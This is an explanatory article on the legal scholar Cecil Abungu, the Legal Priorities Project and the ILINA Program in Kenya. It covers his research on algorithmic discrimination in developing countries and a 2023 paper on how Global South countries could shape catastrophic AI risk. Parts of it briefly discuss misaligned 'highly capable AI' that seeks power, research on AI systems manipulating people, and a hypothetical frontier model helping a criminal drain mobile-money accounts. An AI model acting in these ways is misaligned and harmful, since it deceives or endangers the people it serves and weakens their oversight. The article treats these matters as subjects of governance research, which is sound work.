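# Cecil Abungu, the Legal Priorities Project and the ILINA Program: AI risk and governance seen from Africa

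## Abungu's research with the Legal Priorities Project, from 2020

Cecil Abungu is a legal scholar who works on the risks and governance of artificial intelligence, mostly from the perspective of African and other Global South countries. He earned his first law degree at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's at Harvard Law School, and he is a PhD student at the University of Cambridge. Strathmore Law School (2021) introduced him to a colloquium audience that May as a teaching fellow who had published in journals of comparative and constitutional law. He now coordinates the ILINA Program, a Kenya-based research and fellowship programme on AI governance and safety. His biography at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *Cecil Abungu*) also lists a lectureship at Strathmore and an advisory role at the AI Futures Fellowship.

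Abungu began researching AI with funding from the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him as one of twelve research affiliates.

"Global South" broadly means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The boundary is loose, and Abungu included Singapore in a 2023 paper but excluded it from another in 2024. A global catastrophic risk is one that could seriously damage human wellbeing across the world, such as an engineered pandemic.

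### The Legal Priorities Project and its turn to AI

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. LPP's launch post of August 2020 traces the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* dates the organisation's roots to 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. Winter, the director, said in Hear This Idea's interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021) that the starting idea was that legal scholars should rank their possible research questions, ideally from first principles and evidence.

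LPP based its ranking on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A lawyer who holds this view will rate a legal question partly by what it means for people not yet born. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) argue that the standard case for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individual action. If they are right, lawyers have a reason to take an interest. In 2020, LPP chose four areas: advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. Its research agenda, *Legal priorities research* (Winter and colleagues, 2021), kept three of them as focus areas and replaced climate change with research on research itself.

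By 2023 the Legal Priorities Project was focusing more on AI and less on its other subjects, and it gave several reasons in its annual report for 2022. Its staff expected transformative AI sooner than before, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made lawmakers more willing to take the subject seriously, and researchers were converging on useful measures such as safety evaluations. The staff also thought that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to longtermism since the crisis at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded longtermist projects. The organisation changed its name to the Institute for Law and AI sometime between May 2023, when it posted the report under its old name, and August 2024, by which time its topic page on the EA Forum had the new one.

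The same report announced a greater focus on US law, on the reasoning that if transformative AI came soon, a US laboratory would probably build it. Abungu's research has gone in a different direction from the organisation that first funded it. Two of LawAI's three research teams now work on US and EU law, and the third develops new legal concepts.

Abungu's link with LPP began before its official launch. According to its *Highlights from LPP's field-building efforts*, 72 people applied for its first Summer Research Fellowship in 2020 and six got places. LPP encouraged applicants to suggest a topic and most fellows kept theirs, so Abungu probably chose the subject of his article himself. The article is about borrowers, job applicants and defendants who face algorithms today, which is not an obviously longtermist subject.

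### How an algorithm comes to discriminate

Abungu (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Discrimination in Developing Countries*, asks how such countries can stop machine-learning algorithms from producing unlawful discrimination that nobody can prevent or prove. In machine learning, one algorithm analyzes past cases, the training data, and produces a function that captures correlations in them but does not explain them. A second algorithm applies that function to new people, for example to grant one applicant a loan and refuse another.

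Discrimination can enter at the modelling stage, because a large data set usually fits more than one function. Designers have to add assumptions about what the best one looks like, which computer scientists call an inductive bias. Abungu's illustration is a hiring tool whose designers must settle what a "good" employee is. (Many computer scientists would call that a choice of target and keep "inductive bias" for something narrower, but the legal point survives: a human judgement, prejudices included, sits inside the tool before any data goes in.)

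Training carries past prejudice into a system. If a bank's officers turned away women for decades, its files will reflect that, and a function fitted to those files will reproduce the prejudice. Some systems learn while running, by trying out different rules on live cases, and the danger for these is that the environment they learn in does not represent the population. Discrimination can also arise from how a system is used. A company may build a tool for country A and sell it in country B without adjusting it, and the groups that lose out in B may be ones the designers never thought about. This matters a good deal for countries that import most of their software.

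Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, or direct discrimination, occurs when a decision-maker uses a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex, or a stand-in for it. For example, a lender might mark down applicants for their ethnicity. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, occurs when an apparently neutral rule harms a protected group much more than others and the decision-maker has no acceptable justification. A lender that rewards heavy smartphone use may cause disparate impact if one ethnic group mostly lives where mobile coverage is poor.

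### Why proof gets harder

A claimant usually has to tie the harm to a particular characteristic the decision-maker considered or a particular policy with an uneven effect. Courts have managed this imperfectly when the decision-maker is a human manager. Abungu argues that when the decision comes from a function that combines a great many inputs, nobody can say with confidence which input caused the harm, and some systems revise their functions as they run.

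Banning the protected characteristic from the inputs does not help much, since an algorithm can reconstruct it from the remaining data. Banning proxies for it as well has the same problem. Drawing on the legal scholar Talia Gillis, Abungu adds that a ban can even widen disparities, because the algorithm must then treat the same data the same way for everyone. For example, a gap in someone's employment record may mean different things in a privileged group and a marginalised one.

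Even after a claimant in a disparate impact case shows an unequal effect, many legal systems let the defendant justify it, and a company will cite efficiency or wider access to credit. The claimant must then propose an alternative that achieves the same aim with less harm. Someone refused a loan can hardly do that without the code, the data or a computer scientist.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues are more optimistic. They have argued that human decisions are more opaque than algorithms, and that algorithms might make discrimination easier to find. Abungu concedes part of this, but replies that the law's existing tests suit human decisions and must change to work on algorithms, and that one flawed function can repeat its error across a whole market. The two positions are closer than they look, because the optimistic view depends on somebody being able to inspect the detailed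 records that Kleinberg and colleagues want designers to keep of an algorithm's objective, inputs and training procedure.

### Checks before and after deployment

To check an algorithm for discrimination before it is deployed, reviewers need readable code or open access to the training data. They can then write a non-discrimination rule as a formal property and check the model against it, or express the rule as a mathematical formula over the data. They can also examine the objective the designers gave the algorithm. But there is little agreement on how much bias counts as discrimination, so a tool can pass under one definition and fail under another. Reviewers also can't determine how a system will behave with real applicants by reading its code.

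For that reason Abungu puts more hope in scrutiny of outcomes. Florian Tramèr and colleagues built FairTest, a toolkit that searches an algorithm's outputs for strong associations with protected characteristics. Gillis and Jann Spiess proposed a "discrimination stress test", modeled on regulators' stress tests for banks, in which a regulator runs the algorithm on a hypothetical population and looks at who gets what. If the results are bad, the operator can reject the algorithm and build another. This approach is harder to apply to systems that keep changing. Google updated its search algorithm more than 3,200 times in 2018, so an audit may describe a version that is no longer in use.

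Outcome tests also need data about groups, and much of Abungu's argument about developing countries hangs on this. Take an invented lender. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups and approves 600 from the first and 360 from the second, which is 60% against 36%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives

$$\frac{0.36}{0.60} = 0.6.$$

Under a common rule of thumb, which Abungu cites in a footnote, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so a regulator would have reason to investigate. But if nobody had recorded the applicants' ethnicity, the regulator would see only that 960 of the 2,000 applicants, or 48%, were approved, and could not compute the ratio.

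Even the ratio doesn't show whether the algorithm made things worse. If the lender's human staff had earlier approved 50% and 25% of the two groups, a ratio of 0.5, the software narrowed the relative gap. If they had approved 50% and 40%, it widened the gap considerably. Gillis's method requires this sort of baseline. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's method, as Abungu reads it, does too. It compares an algorithm's false positive and false negative rates between groups.

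### Three foundations, five countries

Abungu concludes that these remedies depend on a habit of transparency, with regular statistics on the disparities that protected groups face; on non-government groups that monitor algorithmic decisions; and on an executive agency or independent office that actively polices discrimination.

He takes his models from the United States and Britain. The news organisation ProPublica could compare predicted with actual reoffending for about ten thousand criminal defendants because Florida has strong open-records laws. In Britain, the non-profit Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants sued over an algorithm that sorted visa applications, and the Home Office dropped the algorithm before the court decided the case. The suit relied on statistics already available and on what the government disclosed in correspondence. It also depended on luck,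 since the tool came to light when lawyers visited a visa processing centre.

To cover the developing world, Abungu looked at Kenya, India, Nigeria, South Africa and the Philippines. His annexure has one table on where algorithms already make important decisions and four on the foundations. He found no non-government group in any of the five countries that was especially attentive to algorithmic decisions, and no executive agency with a significant role in policing discrimination. His other findings vary more between countries.

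| Country | Main uses of algorithms | Independent bodies | Access to public records | Statistics on protected groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Credit scoring; planned housing allocation | Several commissions, no evidence of proactive work | Offices often ignore or refuse requests | One-off studies |
| India | Credit scoring, predictive policing, school dropouts | Commission without enforcement powers | No proof of an open culture | No entry |
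| Nigeria | Credit scoring | Commission with doubtful independence | Few replies; court orders hard to enforce | Mostly one-off studies |
| South Africa | Police surveillance and prediction | Commission short of powers; Equality Courts hear complaints | From full disclosure to silence | Gender and race only |
| Philippines | Credit scoring | Commission, no evidence of regular policing | Varies by agency | Yearly figures by sex; frequent figures on ethnic inequality |

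Abungu concludes that the countries struggle on all three elements, which is a little stronger than the annexure supports. The Philippines frequently publishes figures that track ethnic inequality over time, which is close to the baseline an auditor would want. South Africa's Equality Courts accept cases from commissions and cases in the public interest, so enforcement there does not depend entirely on the injured person. The entry on India's human rights commission reads "there is evidence" of proactive investigation, but the main text reports none in any country, so the entry is most likely missing a "no".

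This was a desk survey of statutes, news stories, company statements and reports by non-profits. It is decent evidence that rights on paper often fail in practice, since several of its sources document ignored requests for information. It is weaker evidence that something does not exist. "No evidence" of a watchdog group means that a search did not find one, and Abungu's own footnotes include a 2021 article on whether predictive policing in India discriminates against minorities, so someone was examining the issue. He also did not assess Britain or the United States by the same criteria, and cites only a handful of successes there. He extends his findings from five countries to "a vast majority" of developing ones because he expects similar governance and incomes to bring similar results. That seems plausible for similar states with smaller budgets, but he does not test it.

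Abungu proposes reforms to address these gaps. Statistics bureaus and private users of algorithms should publish regular analyses of how protected groups fare. Companies should disclose crucial details such as training data. Courts might stop requiring claimants to propose a better alternative, and governments could require proof that a tool's designers considered local conditions. Abungu would make the executive responsible for enforcement because human rights commissions rarely have the resources. But police forces in India and South Africa use some of the tools in his annexure, and an agency under the same government may not be keen to investigate them.

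Isaac Rutenberg, who directed Strathmore's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law, responded to the paper at the colloquium on 11 May 2021. Strathmore Law School reported that he accepted that algorithms may discriminate on a greater scale but argued that this makes the discrimination only easier to identify, not worse. He added that pointing out discrimination is not the same as preventing it, and he wanted to know more about who writes the algorithms and what bias they bring from their own context. Abungu has a good answer to the first point, because discrimination is easier to identify only where someone holds the data. The second point is harder to answer, because an audit prevents discrimination only if an agency acts on it, and the agency is the foundation Abungu found missing in all five countries.

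### Later subjects

LPP made Abungu a research affiliate after the fellowship, and he later won grants for further work on longtermism, including a fellowship for students in Africa. LawAI also lists him as a fellow, without a date, for a project under Cullen O'Keefe on how to govern AI to address the core issues behind safety, security and ethical risks. LawAI's staff biography, *Cecil Abungu*, lists among his recent subjects liability regimes for highly capable AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at important tasks. A longer LawAI biography adds traditional African thought on the long-term future.

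Both biographies also mention the role poorer countries might play in governing catastrophic risks from AI, which became the subject of his 2023 paper. He gave a related talk at LPP's 2022 summer institute, reflecting on longtermist AI governance research from a Global South perspective.

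## The ILINA Program: origin, aims and fellowships

The ILINA Program recruits early-career Africans, teaches them about the risks of advanced AI and pays some of them to do research. According to its home page, *ilinaprogram.org*, it offers Africans a platform to learn about AI safety, study it and act on it. The programme at first had broader interests. Abungu was running a course on effective altruism for African students in 2021, and as late as 2024 an ILINA fellow could choose to work on animal welfare.

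### Beginnings and money

The first grant on record is $5,000 for Abungu, listed in the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May-August 2021* grant report. It was to cover his pay and the final meeting of a course for "privileged African university students". The fund made seven grants to local organisers in that round, and this was the smallest.

Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder of work on global catastrophic risks, recommended a grant of $294,000 to Abungu for a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism. The fellowship was for advanced and recent undergraduates from across Anglophone Africa. The grant page has no date and does not mention ILINA, but the organiser, format and intended fellows match ILINA's, so the money probably paid for its early rounds.

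Those rounds most likely began in 2022. In its call for 2024 applicants, the ILINA Program said it had run a seminar and fellowship for the previous two years. The 2026 round was the fifth, which is consistent with one round a year since 2022. The 2024 call does not name a founder or explain the programme's name. LawAI gives Abungu's title as coordinator, and only a commenter on a funding request calls him the founder. He may well have been, since he raised money in his own name for a fellowship of this kind.

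That funding request, the ILINA Program's *ILINA junior research fellowship*, appeared on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects. ILINA asked for enough to pay each junior research fellow $12,000 and to cover shared workspaces and travel to conferences. The request was approved, and Abungu arranged for the money to go through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), ILINA's fiscal sponsor (a registered organisation that receives grants on behalf of a project). The request is undated, but it mentions a spring seminar, which matches ILINA's 2026 calendar and not its 2024 one.

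### How the fellowship works

In each round, fellows first attend a seminar that introduces the subject and then spend several months on their own research project with a mentor. In 2024 the seminar was also open to undergraduates who were not fellows, in person in Nairobi or online from anywhere in Africa.

The 2026 terms come from *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board. An AI system wrote the listing's summary, so small details may be inaccurate.

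| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | 12 weeks, mid-June to late August | Weekly, April to June |
| Research | Early September to late November, at least 20 hours a week | August to November, at least 20 hours a week |
| Pay | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Subjects | AI governance, technical AI alignment, animal welfare, pandemics and biological risks | AI and global catastrophic risks, in a governance or a technical track |
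| Applicants | Recent graduates from Africa | Early-career researchers with a degree by August 2026 |

Applications for 2026 closed on 27 February. The governance track was for people with a background in the social sciences or humanities, and the technical track required quantitative skills and programming in Python. Most of the work was remote, with occasional in-person meetings.

The rise in pay mostly reflects a longer project. A 2024 fellow who worked the minimum hours for twelve weeks worked 240 hours, at about $14.60 an hour. If the 2026 project filled all four months, or about seventeen weeks, the minimum was 340 hours and the rate about $14.70. These hours exclude time spent in seminars. The $12,000 in the Manifund request would come to about $35 an hour for the same 340 hours. ILINA said it wanted this amount to match the pay of other fellowships on existential risk from AI.

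Pay affects who can take part, because a graduate on a part-time stipend may need another income. Amelia Midwa, a former editor-in-chief of the Strathmore Law Review, was an ILINA research fellow and a tax litigation intern at PwC Kenya at the same time, according to JEPA Africa's *Amelia Midwa*. A higher stipend would make it easier to apply without a second job or family money, which could open the fellowship to people less well off than the "privileged" students on the 2021 course.

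### From longtermism to law and policy

The fellowship that Open Philanthropy paid for covered effective altruism and longtermism in general. By 2025 ILINA had written a separate list of AI governance questions, though it still framed them in terms of the long-term future. The *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* opens with the claim that advanced AI is likely to transform that future radically. ILINA wanted research that would help governments, donors or other researchers understand the risks or decide what to do about them.

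Questions on ILINA's 2025 list included how existing legal standards could help prevent a catastrophe and how to stop advanced AI from enabling large biological attacks. The two about the Global South were how to make governments there more concerned about existential risk, and what those governments and their citizens could do to steer AI development towards safety. Abungu's 2023 paper is about the second of these. Applicants could also pick a topic from a collection by the AI governance researcher Markus Anderljung, or propose any other strong project on preventing catastrophe.

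The ILINA Program's governance list for 2026, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, does not use the word "existential", which appears three times in the 2025 list. In 2025 ILINA wanted to know how to get governments to worry. A year later it wrote that African policymakers increasingly saw the need for AI policy, and it wanted fellows to advise them.

ILINA's aim has probably changed less than its vocabulary. It told donors in its Manifund request that the fellowship would help talented Africans go on to work on existential risk from AI, and the 2026 list still covers low-probability catastrophic risks. But the newer questions are narrower. A lawyer could plausibly answer one in four months, and most would also interest people who have never heard of longtermism.

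### The seven governance areas

Three of the seven areas for 2026 are specifically about Africa or the Global South. The first is African AI policymaking. ILINA wants fellows to turn evidence, such as test results for AI models or data on how AI affects African countries, into recommendations that also serve AI safety. Fellows might also study how US policy and geopolitics limit what African governments can do.

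The second concerns the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI. Other countries often end up following EU rules, a pattern known as the Brussels effect, and ILINA expects something similar here. It asks how a country that borrows from EU law should adapt it when its regulators have less capacity and its safety goals differ. Transparency laws often failed in practice in the countries Abungu surveyed, and a copied AI statute could easily fail too. ILINA also asks how Global South countries could shape the effect of EU law on them.

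The third, threat modelling for the Global South, is described below, as is whistleblower protection, one of the more general areas. In another general area, fellows design and run tests of how people might misuse AI systems, deliberately or by accident, for example to manipulate others, censor them or produce chemical weapons. Another covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. ILINA asks how the law of agency, tort and contract applies to them, what technical guardrails are supposed to achieve, and who should be responsible for putting them in place.

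The last area covers legal doctrine more broadly. Lawyers need to determine how much AI differs from technologies they already regulate, because that decides whether they can extend existing law or need new law. Liability is the obvious test case. If a developer could not have predicted a harm, a court has to decide which precautions were technically feasible and reasonable to expect.

### Whistleblowers when experts disagree

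Whistleblower laws stop employers from punishing staff who report wrongdoing. Legislators designed the established laws for harms such as financial fraud and unsafe workplaces. A law may protect an employee who had a "reasonable belief" that something was wrong, or who reported a "foreseeable and material risk". ILINA argues that both standards become ambiguous when applied to AI safety, because experts dispute how dangerous new capabilities are and existing regulations do not cover some long-term risks.

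In a hypothetical case, an engineer finds that an unreleased model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. One biologist tells the company that the advice would help an attacker, but another says that the hard part is laboratory skill, which the model cannot supply. The company sides with the second biologist. The engineer goes to a regulator, and the company fires her.

If the court asks only whether some qualified expert shares her belief, she wins, but so would almost anyone who raised an alarm about advanced AI, since most positions in that debate have a qualified defender. She may well lose if most experts must share it, and so would other people who notice a danger before their field does. The second rule seems worse to me for a technology that changes this quickly, but a company would fairly object that the first leaves it unable to discipline anyone who leaks its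 research.

Materiality raises a similar problem. Suppose the chance that the release leads to an attack killing a million people is 1 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths is

$$1{,}000,000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 100,$$

which any safety inspector would call material. A court that wants the harm to be reasonably likely would still dismiss it. Multiplying does not settle the experts' disagreement either. If one biologist puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths is either 1,000 or 0.1.

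A legislature could avoid some of this by protecting reports of fact instead of forecasts, for example a report that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run. That would not help an employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company followed all its own rules. ILINA is open to proposals for new frameworks, work on particular standards, and comparisons between countries or industries. It expects applicants to show who would gain protection and in what circumstances.

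### Threat modelling for the Global South

Threat modelling means mapping the steps that could lead to a harm in order to find places to interrupt them. ILINA wants fellows to do this for harms specifically relevant to the Global South, especially those that would not occur without frontier AI (the most capable systems).

In one hypothetical pathway, a criminal with little technical skill uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a mobile-money service that most people in the country use instead of a bank. The criminal empties thousands of accounts, the operator suspends the service, and shops can no longer take payments. The model's developer could interrupt this sequence by blocking the request, the operator by finding the flaw first, and the central bank by requiring a backup system. The same flaw would do much less damage in a country where most people also have bank cards.

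The condition about frontier AI is hard to apply. Fraudsters can already steal mobile money by tricking people over the phone, so a model that only makes those calls cheaper adds to an existing harm. It is unclear whether a tenfold increase would count as a new harm, and a fellow would have to decide that early on. On a strict reading, the condition excludes the discriminatory credit scoring in Abungu's first AI article, since a lender can discriminate with much simpler software.

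ILINA expects fellows to rely on literature reviews and probably on interviews with experts. These methods can identify plausible pathways and the weak steps in them, but they are less useful for judging how likely a pathway is, particularly when there are few past incidents to study.

### Fellows and results

Individual fellows' research follows these interests fairly closely. Midwa worked on how US tort law bears on AI governance. Gathoni Ireri, a psychology graduate and junior research scholar at ILINA, studies how policy can reduce the risk of AI systems manipulating people. Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri* also lists her as a research assistant at the University of Cape Town AI Initiative.

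In its 2024 call, ILINA named three programmes that its alumni had joined: the research fellowship at GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), the AI Futures Fellowship and a training course run by Animal Advocacy Africa. It later told donors on Manifund that it had a "creditable record" of helping Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations. The GovAI fellowship is better evidence of outside recognition than the AI Futures Fellowship, because Abungu advises the latter.

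It is hard to tell from this how much difference ILINA makes. The programme selects its fellows carefully, and some would presumably have entered the field anyway. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but ILINA offers no such comparison in its calls or its funding request. It also does not give cohort sizes there, so a donor cannot work out the share of fellows who stayed in the field or the cost per fellow who stayed.

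### Ties to the Legal Priorities Project

The documented links between ILINA and LPP, now LawAI, are Abungu's affiliation and fellowship at LawAI. Neither means that LawAI has funded ILINA, mentored its fellows or run projects with it. LPP's support for Abungu also came about two years before ILINA's first round.

LawAI and ILINA share some interests. LawAI has a team working on EU law, and ILINA studies how that law will affect countries outside the EU. Abungu's research on liability for highly capable AI is close to the liability questions ILINA sets its fellows. Like LPP's first fellowship, ILINA's leaves much of the choice of topic to applicants, and in 2025 it told them to treat its questions as starting points for their own projects. Abungu may have taken this approach from his summer at LPP, though many research fellowships work the same way.

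## The 2023 argument that Global South countries can affect whether dangerous AI is built

Abungu wrote *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (December 2023) with two ILINA colleagues, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan. They argue that Global South countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence whether the world ends up with AI that might cause a global catastrophe.

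They think most researchers on catastrophic AI risk assume, without saying so, that Global South countries can play only a marginal role, and they argue against this assumption. Most proposals for governing advanced AI concern the United States, China and Europe, where the leading companies and most of the investment are. As another sign of the assumption, the paper cites a 2023 hiring round in which Open Philanthropy preferred specialists in US, EU, UK and Chinese policy.

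The paper is about "highly capable AI", which it defines by three conditions taken from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Such a system outperforms the best humans at high-level tasks, makes and carries out plans using a model of the real world, and has strategic awareness, meaning roughly that it understands what it could do with power over people and its surroundings. A chess program that beats every human doesn't qualify, because it only plans moves on a board.

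The danger is that such a system would be misaligned. Abungu and colleagues take this danger as a premise and defend it only briefly. They note that nobody fully understands how neural networks reach their decisions, that AI development continues quickly, and that AI capabilities look increasingly human-like. They then ask the reader to accept that a catastrophe is plausible.

Their four claims all have the form "if AI development keeps working in this way, then some Global South countries will matter", so each can become stronger or weaker as the technology changes.

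### Hosting the computers

If highly capable AI mainly requires more computing power and more data, a government with a suitable machine on its territory can set conditions on how the machine is used. The main example is India, whose National Supercomputing Mission had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, four of them among the 500 fastest in the world. The best of these, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th. The chipmaker Nvidia and the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries were planning a more powerful system. But companies often keep their AI clusters off the list, so India was probably further behind the frontier than AIRAWAT's rank suggests.

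Developers can also rent computing power over the internet, as OpenAI did from Microsoft to train GPT-4. The machines are in the cloud provider's own data centres or in colocation data centres, where several tenants lease space and an operator supplies the building, power, cooling and network connections. The world has tens of thousands of data centres. The paper uses an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that only about 325 to 1,400 of them were large enough to host an AI supercomputer, meaning a capacity of at least 10 megawatts (MW). If some of these are in the Global South, their host governments gain some say over training.

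Abungu and colleagues argue that companies can train models far from home because training, unlike serving customers, does not require a constant exchange of data with users. This is their reply to the objection that companies train their models close to home. GPT-4, for example, was trained in a data centre in Iowa. They add that land is cheaper in many Global South countries, that governments there are keen to offer tax incentives, and that data protection laws may force companies to do some training locally.

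The paper proposes that anyone who uses a state supercomputer such as AIRAWAT should have to report large training runs and pause them if the model shows dangerous capabilities or signs of misalignment. Private operators would also have to report large runs, and might have to check who their customers are. For data centres that foreign companies use, host governments could fine those that fail to report, inspect sites at random and cooperate with an American or international regulator. The authors concede that US regulation would probably remain the main control on US companies, so host governments would mainly help with inspections.

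### A solar farm in the Northern Cape

To show that data centres in the Global South already pass the 10 MW mark, the paper points out that a dedicated 10 MW solar farm serves Amazon's data centre in South Africa. This inference doesn't work. Ten megawatts is the plant's maximum output, and solar plants produce nothing at night. Amazon expected up to 28,000 megawatt-hours a year from it, which averages out at

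$$\frac{28{,}000\ \text{MWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \approx 3.2\ \text{MW}.$$

The plant is also separate from the data centre. TechCentral reported that its power would travel over the national grid to Amazon's facilities, including the data centres in Cape Town. Amazon is in effect buying a quantity of solar electricity while its buildings draw whatever they need from the grid, so a data centre could use 2 MW or 50 MW under the same contract. The 60 MW solar project for Microsoft in Singapore, which the paper also mentions, doesn't measure the size of a data centre either. The paper's better evidence is that Singapore awarded 80 MW of new data centre capacity to four operators, including Microsoft, because that figure is the capacity of the data centres themselves. An equal split would give each operator 20 MW.

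A bigger problem is that 10 MW is no longer a useful threshold for frontier training. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November was one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, roughly a hundred times the 2023 threshold. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the site probably has between 740 and 1,450 MW. A single training run might not use all of that, but even a tenth would be about ten times the threshold.

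This weakens the claim about hosting considerably. A 10 MW data centre in Cape Town could still run or fine-tune AI models, but it is a poor candidate for training the next frontier model. The three largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking and the five largest planned ones are all in the United States. The claim is strongest for India, where Amazon and Microsoft had each announced more than a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of data centres over ten years. But that capacity was probably to be spread over several sites, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

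Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as still concentrated mainly in the United States and China. India or another country with cheap power and a lot of investment could still meet the condition, but for most of the Global South it looks further off than in 2023.

### Workers who rate a model's answers

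Companies often adjust a language model using people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a base model that has already learned from a large amount of text. The model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, and human workers pick the better ones. A second model, the preference model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score. In the usual version, if answers A and B get scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

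$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 would give about 73%. Finally, the company trains the base model to produce answers that score highly.

Abungu and colleagues give three reasons why RLHF may matter for highly capable AI even if it cannot make such AI safe. Companies may keep using it until one of their models turns out to be highly capable. Its partial success also lets them argue against limits on development by presenting their models as safe enough. And it may give developers the confidence to keep experimenting with stronger systems.

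The link between Global South labour and RLHF is somewhat weaker than the paper's argument requires. Its best example is Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, which labelled data for OpenAI and reportedly paid Kenyan workers about $13 to $16 a day. That work involved labelling harmful text to limit harmful outputs, whereas RLHF involves ranking a model's answers. The RLHF studies described in the paper used other workers. OpenAI found 40 labellers, whose nationalities are unknown, through Upwork and Scale AI. Anthropic used US-based workers on Amazon's MTurk platform and others from Upwork. The paper also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's suggestion that the more sophisticated tasks tend to go to richer countries.

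The authors propose making this work more expensive through higher minimum wages, compulsory psychological support and higher taxes on labelling firms, which would raise developers' costs of building highly capable AI. They suggest that aid and loan conditions could encourage governments to accept the economic loss, and they admit that rich companies might just pay the higher costs.

They probably would. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 labellers at $16 a day for 250 days a year, and a new law doubles their pay. That would add $4 million a year to the developer's costs. Amazon's investment in Anthropic, which the paper cites, was up to $4 billion, a thousand times as much. A country acting alone would also risk losing the work to another.

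A worse difficulty is that a tax on RLHF is partly a tax on safety, since the paper calls RLHF arguably the best known way to align models. Abungu and colleagues assume that companies would not want to release severely misaligned models and so would have to bear the cost. But a company could buy less feedback or replace the workers with AI feedback. Labour rights, which the paper mentions as a side benefit, are a much stronger reason for better pay and support.

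It is unclear whether the condition still holds in 2026. AI companies disclose little about whom they hire for this work, and the paper named AI feedback as a possible replacement. The paper predicted that humans would keep a major role alongside the newer methods, but even if they have, they may not live in the Global South.

### Fine-tuning open models

If companies release a powerful model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), anyone with enough skill can train the model further. Abungu and colleagues worry that a developer in India or Singapore could turn an open model into a riskier one, by accident or on purpose.

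They rely mostly on models that learn by imitating others. Researchers made the chatbot Vicuna by training Meta's open LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. When GPT-4 judged the quality of their answers, Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. But later tests suggested that imitation models pick up a confident style without the knowledge behind it. Orca, a small model trained on a larger model's explanations as well as its answers, did better. Newer techniques had also made fine-tuning possible on modest hardware.

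These examples show at most a weaker model approaching a stronger one, not a fine-tuned model becoming highly capable in the paper's sense. The argument works if somebody has already built highly capable AI and released it openly, but then a developer in Canada or Poland could cause the same trouble. So the argument is a good reason to include India in a system of rules, but it doesn't show that India has distinctive influence.

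The paper proposes that developers who fine-tune the most advanced models should assess the risks and report problems to a government agency, with lighter requirements for small firms. A fine-tuned model that matches the leading models would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release, and government approval if its risks were severe or very uncertain. The paper acknowledges that many Global South countries lack the capable agencies this requires, but argues that India and Singapore run effective bodies when the goal matters enough to them, as in tax collection.

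Open release still has official support. The United Nations includes the development of open AI models in the agenda of its new forum on AI, as part of bridging AI divides. Hardware is a more serious limit in Africa. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* cites a report that put the cost of one Nvidia A100 chip at 75% of GDP per person in Kenya and 22% in South Africa. Even these figures look too low for the full purchase price, since 75% of Kenya's GDP per person is about $1,500. The condition therefore still seems to hold for India and Singapore, but an African team is much more likely to adapt a small model than to fine-tune a frontier one.

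### Bargaining over international rules

The remaining claim is that Global South governments could use diplomacy to shape international rules on AI, as they have shaped rules on other subjects, if such rules become an important way to keep AI safe. Abungu and colleagues strongly emphasize narratives, by which they mean the accounts of a problem that governments adopt and use to win policy arguments.

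In the climate case, many developing countries argued that moving quickly away from fossil fuels would hinder their growth, and that rich countries had caused most of the problem. India made this argument at the Paris conference in 2015. The resulting agreement provides that developed countries should take the lead with absolute cuts in emissions across their economies, but it only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

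The patent case began with TRIPS, a 1990s trade agreement that required countries to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. As HIV/AIDS spread, South Africa and other developing countries argued that public health mattered more than patent rights. In 2001, the African Group at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its allies asked for a special meeting on access to medicines. That November, WTO members adopted a declaration in Doha confirming that governments could license other firms to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without their own drug factories import drugs made under such licenses.

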